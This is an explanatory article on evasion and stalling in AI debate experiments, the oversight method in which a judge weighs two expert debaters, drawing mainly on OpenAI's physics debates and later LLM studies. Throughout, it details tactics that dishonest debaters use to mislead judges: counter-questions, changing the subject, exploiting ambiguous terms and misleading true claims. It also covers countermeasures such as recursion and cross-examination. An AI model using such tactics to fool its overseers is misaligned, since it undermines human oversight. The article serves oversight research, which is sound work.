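# Evasive and stalling tactics observed in human and language-model debate experiments

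## How debate experiments work and what counts as evasion

Debate is a method for getting correct answers from experts whom the questioner cannot check. Two debaters who know more than the judge argue for opposing answers to a question. The judge, who may be a person or a language model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They expected that people would have to train AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to grade, a problem now called scalable oversight. A debate might let a weak judge grade a strong system, because a second system of equal strength would point out the first one's mistakes.

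In most experiments, one debater defends a wrong answer. These debaters have given vague replies, answered questions with questions and changed the subject, which leaves the opponent little to refute and the judge little to base a decision on. OpenAI researchers saw these tactics in 2019 when they had people debate physics problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with a total of 507 human participants and more than 40 experiments with language models.

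### Why honesty should win

In the basic game, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge decides who won, and the game is zero-sum. The judge may be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. When researchers use the game for training, the verdict is the reward, and a model that plays many rounds against a copy of itself should learn whatever tactics win.

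Irving and colleagues hoped that honest debaters would win. Their argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they treat as an empirical matter that might hold for some judges and questions but not others. Where it holds, a liar facing an equally able opponent should usually lose, so the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

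"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses the beaches or the Alaskan summer. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle, and a debater who drops that line to propose Hawaii has conceded. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas competitive debaters lose marks if they leave any argument unanswered.

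Suppose a debater lies about how many primes there are below a billion. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then has to split that half in the same way, so the dispute narrows each round. After about 30 rounds, the two disagree over whether one particular number is prime, and the judge, who until then has only had to check addition, tests that number. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

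The method works on primes because the liar has to give a definite number every time, and a vague answer such as "about half of them" would not help the opponent.

A small experiment in the same paper isolates the advantage a liar gets from not committing to an answer. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and together revealed six pixels to a judging program that could not see the rest. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the games. When the liar could keep its answer open, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest program won 74.4%. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. The game used no language and neither program could lie about a pixel, so it is weak evidence about arguments in words.

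### How a debate can miss the flaw

In an invented example, two debaters have read a bakery's invoices for the year, but the judge has time to read only one invoice. The bakery did not make a profit, but the dishonest debater argues that it did. If the dishonest debater claims a profit of 5,000 dollars and gives a figure for each quarter, the honest debater can pick a false quarterly figure, ask for the monthly figures behind it, pick a false one, and continue until they reach a single invoice that the judge can read.

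A cleverer liar gives no figures. This debater says the bakery is doing well overall. When asked about the spring, the debater says it depends on whether the new oven counts as a cost, then asks why the opponent has ignored the Saturday queues. The honest debater can keep asking, but these answers are too vague for any invoice to contradict.

The liar may instead give figures, including a false one for autumn, and surround them with true remarks about a cheaper supplier, a repaid loan and a rise in cake orders. The honest debater answers some of these remarks so as not to seem beaten. Each debater has five turns, and these run out before anyone checks the autumn invoices.

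A more attentive judge would not solve the problem, as Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's physics debates, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. Someone who doesn't understand a physics problem at all, and hears two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, cannot tell which mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so OpenAI's team wrote rules that draw on their knowledge. These include recursion, which makes the next round about one disputed subclaim from the last, and cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent.

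### Evasion, stalling and honest vagueness

Evasion in a debate means avoiding a precise claim or a direct answer that the opponent could show to be false. Stalling means using up turns, space or the judge's attention without settling the disputed point. In a debate about a bakery, for example, a debater who won't name a figure is evading, and one who talks about suppliers and cakes instead is stalling. A counter-question can do both, since it leaves the original question unanswered and uses up one of the opponent's turns.

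*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026), a study of how company managers answer financial analysts, describes evasion as responding to a question without truly answering it, and separates it from deception, which involves saying false things. The difference matters in a debate because the honest debater can attack an outright falsehood, while an evasive reply may contain nothing untrue.

*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) uses nine labels to classify politicians' answers in interviews. They include dodging (ignoring the question), deflection (starting on topic and then making a different point), answers too general to be useful, and requests for clarification in place of an answer. Each has an obvious counterpart in a debate. OpenAI's researchers had no such scheme for their physics debates and described the tactics by example, without counting them.

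Stalling can do harm without winning the debate. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win, since a method that keeps producing draws is unusable. Stalling works because debates are short. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) limited debates to three rounds and 900 words in total, so a paragraph spent on a side issue took up a sizeable share of what the judge read. Longer debates would create other problems. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) lists prolonging the debate indefinitely among the strategies that must not succeed if debate is to reward the truth.

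It is harder to distinguish evasion from vagueness that nobody can avoid. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's work in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe giving each debater 250 characters for an argument about concepts that the judge did not know. At that length, everyone is ambiguous some of the time. The team rejected a rule that the vaguer debater loses because it would punish honest debaters too.

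People and programs also have trouble identifying evasion outside debate. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to grade managers' answers as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. In 52% of its errors, it marked a direct answer as intermediate, typically because the manager had hedged. For example, one manager was asked whether something was still expected to occur and said the company expected it to occur soon. The classifier treated "soon" as evasion. Human graders also find the intermediate grade difficult. When a second person graded 100 answers, ten of the eleven disagreements involved that grade.

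A better test is how a debater responds when the opponent asks for precision. An honest debater can pick one meaning and keep to it because the argument holds under that meaning, while an evasive debater can't do so without exposing the weak step. Refusing to commit isn't always suspect, because sometimes the truthful reply is that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided the debater can show why ignorance is justified. Without that condition, anyone could escape any question by pleading uncertainty.

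### Physics puzzles and hidden stories

To study evasion in debate, researchers need questions that debaters can answer but judges cannot, and they need to know the right answers themselves. Most of the relevant experiments have used tricky physics problems or questions about long stories.

The physics problems come from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. Barnes and colleagues chose questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, that needed little mathematics, and that no single argument could settle. They also wanted debaters to understand the answer, not just know it. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies did not meet this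 requirement, because videos showed clearly what happens but none of the team could find a compelling explanation of why. They aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Paid writers read each text in full and wrote questions that skimming would not answer. The questions were then tested on people who had 40 seconds with the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. The questions that most of these people got wrong form a hard subset, which is about half of the collection. Readers with unlimited time got 89.1% of the hard questions right by majority vote. One hard question asks why some characters had a limited vocabulary. Someone who hasn't read the story could believe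 either that they had not been alive long enough to learn much English or that they were meeting concepts unknown to them from the laboratory, which are both among the options.

The experimenters take a question about a story, keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and let the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, so that general knowledge would not help the judge. This seems to have worked, since in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

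The judge sees the story only through the debaters' quotations. A quote is verified if software has matched it word for word against the text, and Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotes. The check covers only the wording, so a debater can still choose a line that misleads when read alone, or leave out the sentence after it.

The two tasks invite different kinds of evasion. A single line of the text can settle a dispute about a story, so a debater with a weak case has reason to keep the judge away from that line. Physics debates have no source text and depend instead on phrases such as "the displacement of the iceberg", which the judge half understands and a debater can reinterpret at will. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) emphasises a limit of the story task, which is that the judge is weaker only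 because it lacks the text, while a very capable AI system would also reason better than its supervisor. The paper adds tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which nothing is hidden from the judge.

Many of these experiments include a comparison condition called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert with no opponent. The expert defends the right answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge's position to that of anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If judges do better in debate than in consultancy, the opponent presumably brings out something that the judge's own questions miss.

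### Who decides to be dishonest

In most debate experiments, the researchers assign one debater to defend the wrong answer. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, both debaters choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. They still named a liar in advance for their experiments, and thought this especially useful with human debaters, who may be inclined towards honesty in a way that a trained model would not be. They reasoned that if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to play well should end up honest.

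These experiments show how debaters can defend a wrong answer and which rules make that harder. Because the debaters are told to defend wrong answers, the experiments do not show how often a model would choose to deceive. If such debaters dodged half of the questions put to them, that rate would describe only how people or models behave when carrying out an assignment.

For the same reason, "dishonest debater" refers to the side a debater argues, whatever it believes. A model told to defend the wrong answer may happen to believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) treats this as a threat to the premise of debate, since a debater who sincerely holds a false view might argue for it as persuasively as the opponent argues for the truth. The experimenters recorded the models' prior beliefs and then let them pick a side, but they used subjective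 questions, so there was no right answer to score the judge against.

Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend on questions that have right answers. In their "open debate", one debater defends the answer the same model would give if asked directly, and its opponent defends the other. If the first debater argues for a false answer, the model chose that answer itself, but it most likely got the question wrong rather than chose to deceive.

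## OpenAI's free-text physics debates: unanswered questions and changes of subject

In March 2019, a few months before OpenAI's physics debates, Geoffrey Irving expected evasive debaters to lose. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he imagined a liar who claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The honest debater asks for an algorithm that does this. Irving thought the liar would probably lose by answering that there may be one somewhere. If the liar invents one instead, the honest debater can examine its details, perhaps down to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

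OpenAI staff had tried a few informal debates by then. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell describe two of them, both about theoretical computer science and both with lay judges. In one, about whether random choices let computers solve more problems quickly, the judge said little, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't realize the judge was confused, and so never cleared up the misunderstanding.

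In the other debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for a famously hard logic problem, and the honest debater asked for its central step as a matrix. The liar described the matrix by its effects. The honest debater showed that, on this description, the probabilities no longer added up to one. The liar said that a later step would rescale them, and the honest debater replied that the contradiction came before that step. Every judge identified the liar. This is close to what Irving had hoped for, although the debaters had 3,000 words and followed several tangents before finding their central disagreement.

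### From crowd workers to hour-long judging

The physics debates began with a similarly loose format. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, enough for three or four sentences, and could use a turn however they liked. Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The first was their accuracy before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might defend either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

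The team gave up this plan. Mechanical Turk workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even when the team screened for smart ones, and the team suspected that judges and debaters needed to talk to each other. They switched to very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

Letting the judge speak had helped in the computer science debates because the honest debater needed to know what the judge had misunderstood. In the physics debates, the problem was that when the honest debater tried to focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, the dishonest debater would often change the subject. A judge could insist on an answer, but would first have to know which unanswered questions mattered.

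### The question about uneven ice

Barnes and colleagues print two consecutive turns from one of these debates. The question under debate, from *Thinking Physics*, concerns three baths filled to the brim, each with a floating iceberg. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another a pocket of unfrozen water and the third an iron railway spike. The reader has to say what happens to the water level in each bath when the ice melts. In *Icebergs in Baths*, on the website Physics Forums, a reader called neorich reports the book's answer, which is that the baths whose icebergs contain air or water stay full to the brim, while the level falls in the bath with the spike.

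The honest debater opens by welcoming a point of agreement, presumably that the water level stays the same when a plain iceberg melts. The debater then asks the opponent whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, no matter how its density varied from place to place.

The correct answer is yes. As with the floating ice cube, the ice melts into exactly the volume of water it displaced, however its weight is distributed inside. The honest debater was probably building towards the air bubble, which is an extreme case of uneven density because it weighs almost nothing. If so, answering yes would nearly concede the debate. Answering no would be false, and the honest debater could show this with the reasoning both sides had just accepted for plain ice. It is a very good question, and it pins the opponent down in the way Irving had in mind.

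The dishonest debater begins the reply by asking what the opponent means by the density varying, and doesn't answer yes or no. The honest debater had explained this in the previous sentence, and now has to use part of the next 350 characters to explain it again. The request looks reasonable to a judge who is unsure about density.

Next, the dishonest debater asks whether the honest debater means the case where the overall density stays constant. The question sounds cooperative, but it adds a condition that the argument doesn't need, because the water level stays the same for floating ice of any overall density. If the honest debater accepts the condition, the dishonest debater could later agree about uneven ice but object that an air bubble lowers the overall density, so the agreement doesn't cover the iceberg in dispute.

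The reply ends with a new question, asking why the honest debater gives the same answer for "A" and "W" (most likely the icebergs with air and with water) even though their densities are different. The dishonest debater implies, without stating it as a claim, that different densities should produce different results, which is the mistake that makes the wrong answer attractive. The question is also fair, so the honest debater can't ignore it without seeming evasive. It changes the subject from what the dishonest debater believes about uneven ice to an apparent oddity in the honest debater's case.

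All three sentences of the reply are questions, so the dishonest debater has used a whole turn without asserting anything that could be false.

The researchers thought the debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to try to take control of the debate. They worked with the debaters, so they were in a good position to know. But the debater's words alone don't prove it, because the honest debater hadn't said whether the overall density was fixed, and a careful person who wanted to answer might have asked. The next turn might have shown which it was, but Barnes and colleagues do not print it.

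### How judges lost track

After that reply, one question from the honest debater and three from the dishonest debater are unanswered. If the honest debater answers all three, they have little room left to repeat their own question about uneven ice, and the dishonest debater can ask what a phrase in the new answers means. Two or three turns later, the debaters are discussing the difference between air and water, and a judge would need an excellent memory to notice that nobody answered the question about uneven ice.

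Barnes and colleagues report that judges had trouble keeping track of which objections and questions the debaters had dealt with. A free-text transcript does not list them, so the judge has to make a list while also learning the physics, and must decide, for example, whether a reply that mentions density answers a question about density. Interrupting the debate to ask would help only if the judge had noticed that a point was unanswered.

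This also explains why a debater could get away with the crudest tactic on the researchers' list, which was to ignore a question or a request to focus on one part of the argument. A judge should count this against the debater, but won't if they have forgotten the question.

Dishonest debaters also said that a question wasn't specified well enough to answer. This puts the blame on the person asking, and it is hard to penalise because the complaint is sometimes true. While preparing dishonest arguments for several promising physics questions, the researchers realised that the questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. Since the people who choose the questions can miss this, a judge can hardly assume that every such complaint is evasive.

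Barnes also told Filan that when the honest debater points to a hidden flaw, the dishonest debater may act as though the criticism was about something else, or may reply that the real problem is in the honest debater's argument.

Many of the debates never narrowed to a single disagreement. The debaters kept restating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. Barnes and colleagues say this of debaters in general, so it wasn't only a dishonest tactic. An honest debater who has asked the same question twice without getting an answer has some reason to return to a strong point. But repetition helps the dishonest side more, because nobody examines the weak step in an argument while both debaters are repeating their best points.

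### Misleading arguments built from true statements

The dishonest debater could also do well while answering every question. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that led to the wrong answer within that breakdown but were individually true, so checking them one at a time would find nothing false.

They give no transcript of this tactic, but neorich's post shows how it can work, though neorich was sincerely puzzled and wasn't trying to win a debate. Neorich accepted the book's answer for the water and the spike but thought the level should fall in the bath with the air bubble. Neorich reasoned that air has weight, so an iceberg with air inside displaces a little extra water to support it. When the ice melts, the air escapes into the atmosphere and only the weight of the ice stays in the bath.

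The argument is persuasive, and a judge who checked whether air has weight, or whether the air escapes, would find that neorich was right about both. The mistake is adding up the weights of the ice and the bubble but leaving out the air around the iceberg. Another forum member replied that the argument would hold only if the air in the bubble were highly compressed, and therefore heavier than the same volume of air outside.

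To answer an argument like this, an honest debater has to explain why the whole approach is wrong, which is harder than pointing to a false sentence. In the researchers' experience, debates went worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling constructive case and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. Whoever sets out the problem first decides which quantities the judge thinks about, so an honest debater's objection about another quantity can look like an evasive change of subject.

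### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and colleagues describe these tactics from experience, but don't say how many free-text debates they ran, how often judges chose the right answer or how often any tactic appeared. Their claim that dishonest debaters "often" escaped is the impression of people who took part in or watched the debates. Few people were involved. The four main researchers mostly tested the rules internally, and they thank four contractors by name for taking part. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the team's work, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models.

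The researchers were also looking for failures. They wanted debaters to play to win and changed the rules whenever a problem appeared, so even a careful count of dodges would have given little evidence of how debaters behave under any one set of rules.

Even so, I trust these reports of failure more than I would an equally informal report of success, because one transcript is enough to show that a debater can respond to a precise question with three questions of their own.

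*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a win for the honest side can be misleading, because human debaters may be poor liars, through lack of practice or because they dislike lying. A dishonest win is therefore more informative. If people with little training in deception could avoid giving definite answers to colleagues who knew the physics, a model that had practised over many thousands of debates presumably could too.

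In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited outsiders who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. By then the team had replaced free-text debate with a more complicated set of rules. Barnes planned to start with a pilot of a few volunteers, and expected it to reveal flaws in the experimental set-up before it revealed much about debate itself.

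### A stricter target and more symmetrical turns

The failures led the team to change what it was trying to measure. A statistical comparison might have shown that free-text debate was somewhat better than a single explanation, but the researchers wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so they set the target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. Participants and experimenters also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

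This target was quicker to check than a comparison with baselines, because a few bad debates could show that a set of rules had failed. The team could then identify the problem, change the rules and try again. If a format seemed to work, they would try to break it with more debates, harder questions or a bounty for anyone who could beat it. The time limit also meant the team couldn't rely on the judge's stamina. Judges had struggled with an hour and would now have only ten minutes, so any improvement had to come from the rules.

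Barnes thought it was realistic to hope for better rules. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that political debate is dismal, but people have not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth.

One group of changes concerned who controlled the framing. The researchers wanted both debaters to move at the same time, make a constructive argument, and have the right to attack the other's argument. They worried that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had also pointed to policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities, where attacking a case and building one are known to be unequal tasks.

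In the iceberg debate, each side would have to explain what happens when the ice melts before seeing the other's explanation, so the dishonest debater couldn't spend the opening turn on questions. The judge would see the honest debater's breakdown of the problem alongside the misleading one. Both debaters would then write their objections at the same time. Barnes and colleagues did not test these changes separately from their other new rules, so nobody knows how much the symmetry helped.

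Even when debaters get equal turns, they can ignore an objection. The team considered formal styles of argument and making debaters commit to claims in advance. It settled on recursion as the main remedy, which required the next round to address a disputed claim. But once debaters had to defend a specific claim, the dishonest ones began to exploit ambiguities in its wording.

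## OpenAI's structured debates: shifting meanings, repeated questions and refusal to commit

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had built recursion into a full set of rules for structured debates, which they considered their most promising so far.

### How a structured debate runs

A round opens with a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. The judge eventually decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

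Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four subclaims, and the position and subclaims together can't exceed 250 characters, or about forty words. To save space, a debater can number a piece of text and refer to it by that number later.

The debaters then read each other's arguments and write objections, again within 250 characters. An objection may attack one subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together. The debater who receives it must either concede or challenge it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. Challenging is riskier, because the next round covers only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

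Rounds continue until the debaters reach a set limit or no challenged objection remains. The judge then reads the transcript, using the earlier rounds only for context. By August 2020, when Barnes advertised for volunteers to play the dishonest side, judges had five minutes for the final round.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. In the next round they disagree about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. Their final disagreement is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which the judge can settle by checking a handful of numbers.

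The rules don't specify who picks the objection for the next round. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater pick. This makes the test demanding, because the honest debater must be able to win on whichever point the opponent prefers.

### Keeping the debaters on the subject

Under these rules, the honest debater in the iceberg debate can assert as a subclaim that the water level stays the same when the ice has frozen unevenly, instead of asking whether it does. If the dishonest debater responds with questions but no objection, the judge treats the subclaim as agreed. An objection can become the subject of the next round, so either way nobody has to remember which questions are still open.

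The judge also makes the simplifying assumption that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Strong evidence that a debater has lied or misled should therefore lose that debater the debate, and the judge doesn't have to weigh two whole cases against each other. Barnes and colleagues worried that if judges reward only complete honesty during training, a model that lies a little less than before would get no credit for the improvement and might never learn to be honest.

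The researchers also foresaw that debaters could abuse objections. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, however poor it is. The honest debater might then concede a bad objection because challenging it would put the whole debate at risk. But the researchers told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably good. They were "pretty sure" this instruction was wrong but had not found a better one.

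### Claims with two meanings

When dishonest debaters exploited an ambiguous claim, their arguments had a simple form:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

The dishonest debater argues from X to Y, choosing an X with two meanings. X is true in one sense but doesn't lead to Y, and in the other sense it would lead to Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes that X is true, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the true sense. If the honest debater disputes that X leads to Y, the dishonest debater switches to the sense that does. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

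The researchers saw the tactic in a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Here X is the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases, and Y is that the water spills over.

The dishonest debater could defend either step by switching between two meanings of "the iceberg". If it means only the ice, then it does take up more room below the waterline after the air has gone, but the extra ice fills space that the bubble used to occupy, so the water doesn't rise. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in their combined displacement would make the water spill over, but that displacement doesn't increase.

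The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence pointing out that the opponent earlier needed the total displacement to increase and is now defending only an increase for the ice. The sentence takes up about 220 of the 250 available characters, and to follow it the judge has to compare two rounds while thinking about buoyancy. The researchers found that such explanations didn't work reliably, and expected them to work even less well with less familiar concepts.

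If the phrase had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent intended. But "displacement" might also refer to the water the ice pushes aside through its weight, or include displaced air, and "weight" has two reasonable meanings here. If the debaters can't rule out all the alternatives in the space they have, the dishonest debater will always have at least two left to choose from.

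The researchers observed this tactic and report that phrases that looked straightforward often had several meanings, and that a debate could depend on which one was used. They give no count, so it isn't clear how many debates the tactic decided.

### Cross-examination

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might use. The idea had some support from the digit game, in which Irving and colleagues found that a liar did much worse after committing to an answer. Barnes told Filan that this was hopeless in language because an opponent can always ask something nobody prepared for. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened afterwards.

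This became cross-examination. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, taken just after it wrote that text, answers within the same limit. The judge does not see the exchange, but the questioner can quote it later in an argument. A language model is easy to copy in this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

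In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If asked directly, the dishonest debater would tailor the answer to the step under attack. The copy can't do this because it hasn't seen the attack.

If the copy says it means only the ice's displacement, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, because the water spills only if the total displacement increases and the opponent has claimed an increase only for the ice.

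If the copy says "the iceberg" means both the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the earlier statement that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink when it leaves the ice.

The copy might try to avoid both attacks by answering at random. But under the rules, a questioner can ask about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copies chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, all ten would agree only about once in 500 attempts, so the honest debater could nearly always show the judge a contradiction. The rule also puts honest debaters at risk, because a dishonest opponent can search ten honest answers for a careless one.

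Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity problem by changing the rules. Both reports are weak evidence because the people who designed the rules were judging whether they worked, and they published no win rates comparing debates with and without cross-examination.

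### When the debater refuses to answer

The copy may also refuse to choose, or reply that neither meaning is correct. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question to fix any genuine problem with it and, if the opponent still wouldn't answer, quote the evasion to the judge.

They argue that refusing to commit puts a dishonest debater at a disadvantage. If the copy says that a claim is framed in the wrong way and is neither true nor false, and the dishonest debater later relies on that claim, the honest debater can cite the earlier answer. A debater has to say something specific to make a case, so one who commits to nothing should be unable to make one.

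This works best when the evasive debater needs the claim they refused to endorse. The iceberg argument relies on an increase in displacement to get from escaping air to spilling water, so a debater who won't say what "displacement" covers has trouble using it as a premise. The rules also require both sides to make a positive case, so a debater can't refuse every question and only attack the other side.

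But the evasive debater can often reword the claim. After refusing to explain "displacement", they could write that more of the iceberg is now below the waterline, which has the same two meanings. The honest debater would then have to persuade the judge that the two phrases are equivalent, which again uses up characters and requires the judge to follow the physics.

A refusal may also be sincere. "The iceberg's displacement" has more than two reasonable meanings, so an honest debater who is offered two of them but intended another would have to answer "neither". The judge sees only a short reply and may not know enough to tell a fair complaint from an excuse. This difficulty remained in later work, where Michael and colleagues observe that a judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied. They did not tell their judges to vote automatically against a debater caught lying.

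Barnes and colleagues include an example debate in which the dishonest debater commits to the ice-only meaning, but none in which the debater refuses to answer. They acknowledge that some combination of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination. Their argument gives good reason to think that refusing to answer weakens a case that depends on one particular claim, but no one has shown that judges would penalize the refusal.

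### What cross-examination adds in theory

Barnes and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for confidence. Suppose a liar gives a false result for a computation so large that nobody could write out even one of its intermediate states within the debate. The honest debater asks for the state at the halfway point, intending to attack whichever half contains the error. But any description short enough for the judge fits a huge number of exact states, so the liar can mean one of them when defending the first half and another when defending the second.

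With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the opponent about individual digits of the halfway state, and the copies aren't told which half is in dispute. If their answers are consistent, they describe a single state, and the honest debater can see which half contains an error. If the answers conflict, the honest debater can show the conflict to the judge. In this idealised setting, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long for any person to read.

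The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this leaves open whether real models could carry out the honest strategy, and whether dishonest debaters would have an advantage if both sides had limited computing power. They designed other protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with no such limit.

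The honest debater must also know how the opponent's copies will answer. One reader of Barnes and colleagues' account doubted that two copies of a model would know everything about each other, because two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would be the same model and would also share their internal activations, the intermediate results that a network computes as it works.

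Barnes and colleagues expected this to create another problem, though they had not observed it. A dishonest debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates must make the same move but have no private way to agree on it. They thought the game had no stable solution and might produce strange behaviour in training.

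### Human substitutes for a copy

OpenAI's debaters were people, who can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If an opponent's answer surprised a debater, the debate returned to the round that the question was about. The opponent settled what the disputed phrase meant, and the debate resumed from there, with the honest debater free to make different moves. If a debate ended without backtracking, both debaters must have been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which had the same effect as if their opponent had committed to those answers in advance.

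Backtracking relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking forever and the two sides had to tell each other what they meant to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues thought this acceptable because they only wanted to imitate a mechanism that would constrain a model without relying on good faith. But this reliance limits what the human debates can show about cross-examination, because debaters who were supposed to be devious had to cooperate when shifting a meaning would have helped them.

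The other substitute uses teams of two and needs less trust, but the researchers had not tested it when they described it. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write notes on what they mean. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing a meaning, the opponent's partner comes back, reads the debate and notes up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which came from the returning partner.

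Readers quickly found problems with this. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than an even chance of winning should challenge even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. One reader called this a fatal flaw. The guessing partner also gets to read the whole debate, so a debater could use a challenge to pass on information.

One reader suggested yes-or-no questions as a fix, with the challenger winning if the two teammates gave different answers. But the challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree, and dishonest teammates could agree in advance to always say yes. Another reader compared the shifting debater to someone in a word-guessing game who changes the secret word whenever the guesser gets close. Making the partner name the word from written notes would stop this, but asking the partner a yes-or-no question might not.

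In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version with no guessing. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, because their teammate's answers bind them. Barnes and Christiano do not report how well it worked.

### True subclaims that mislead

Debaters need a subclaim to attack when they use recursion, so they have a problem when every subclaim is true and only the breakdown of the question misleads, as in some of the free-text debates. The 2019 rules allowed objections to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano made this more explicit by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to make the next round about that question.

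For example, neorich argued that the water level should fall when air escapes from a melting iceberg. The honest debater can agree that air has weight and that the air escapes, and then choose the added question. The next round would be about whether these facts support the conclusion, and the honest debater could explain that the argument ignores the air around the iceberg. Barnes and Christiano offer the added question as the solution to a tactic the team had observed, but give no results for it.

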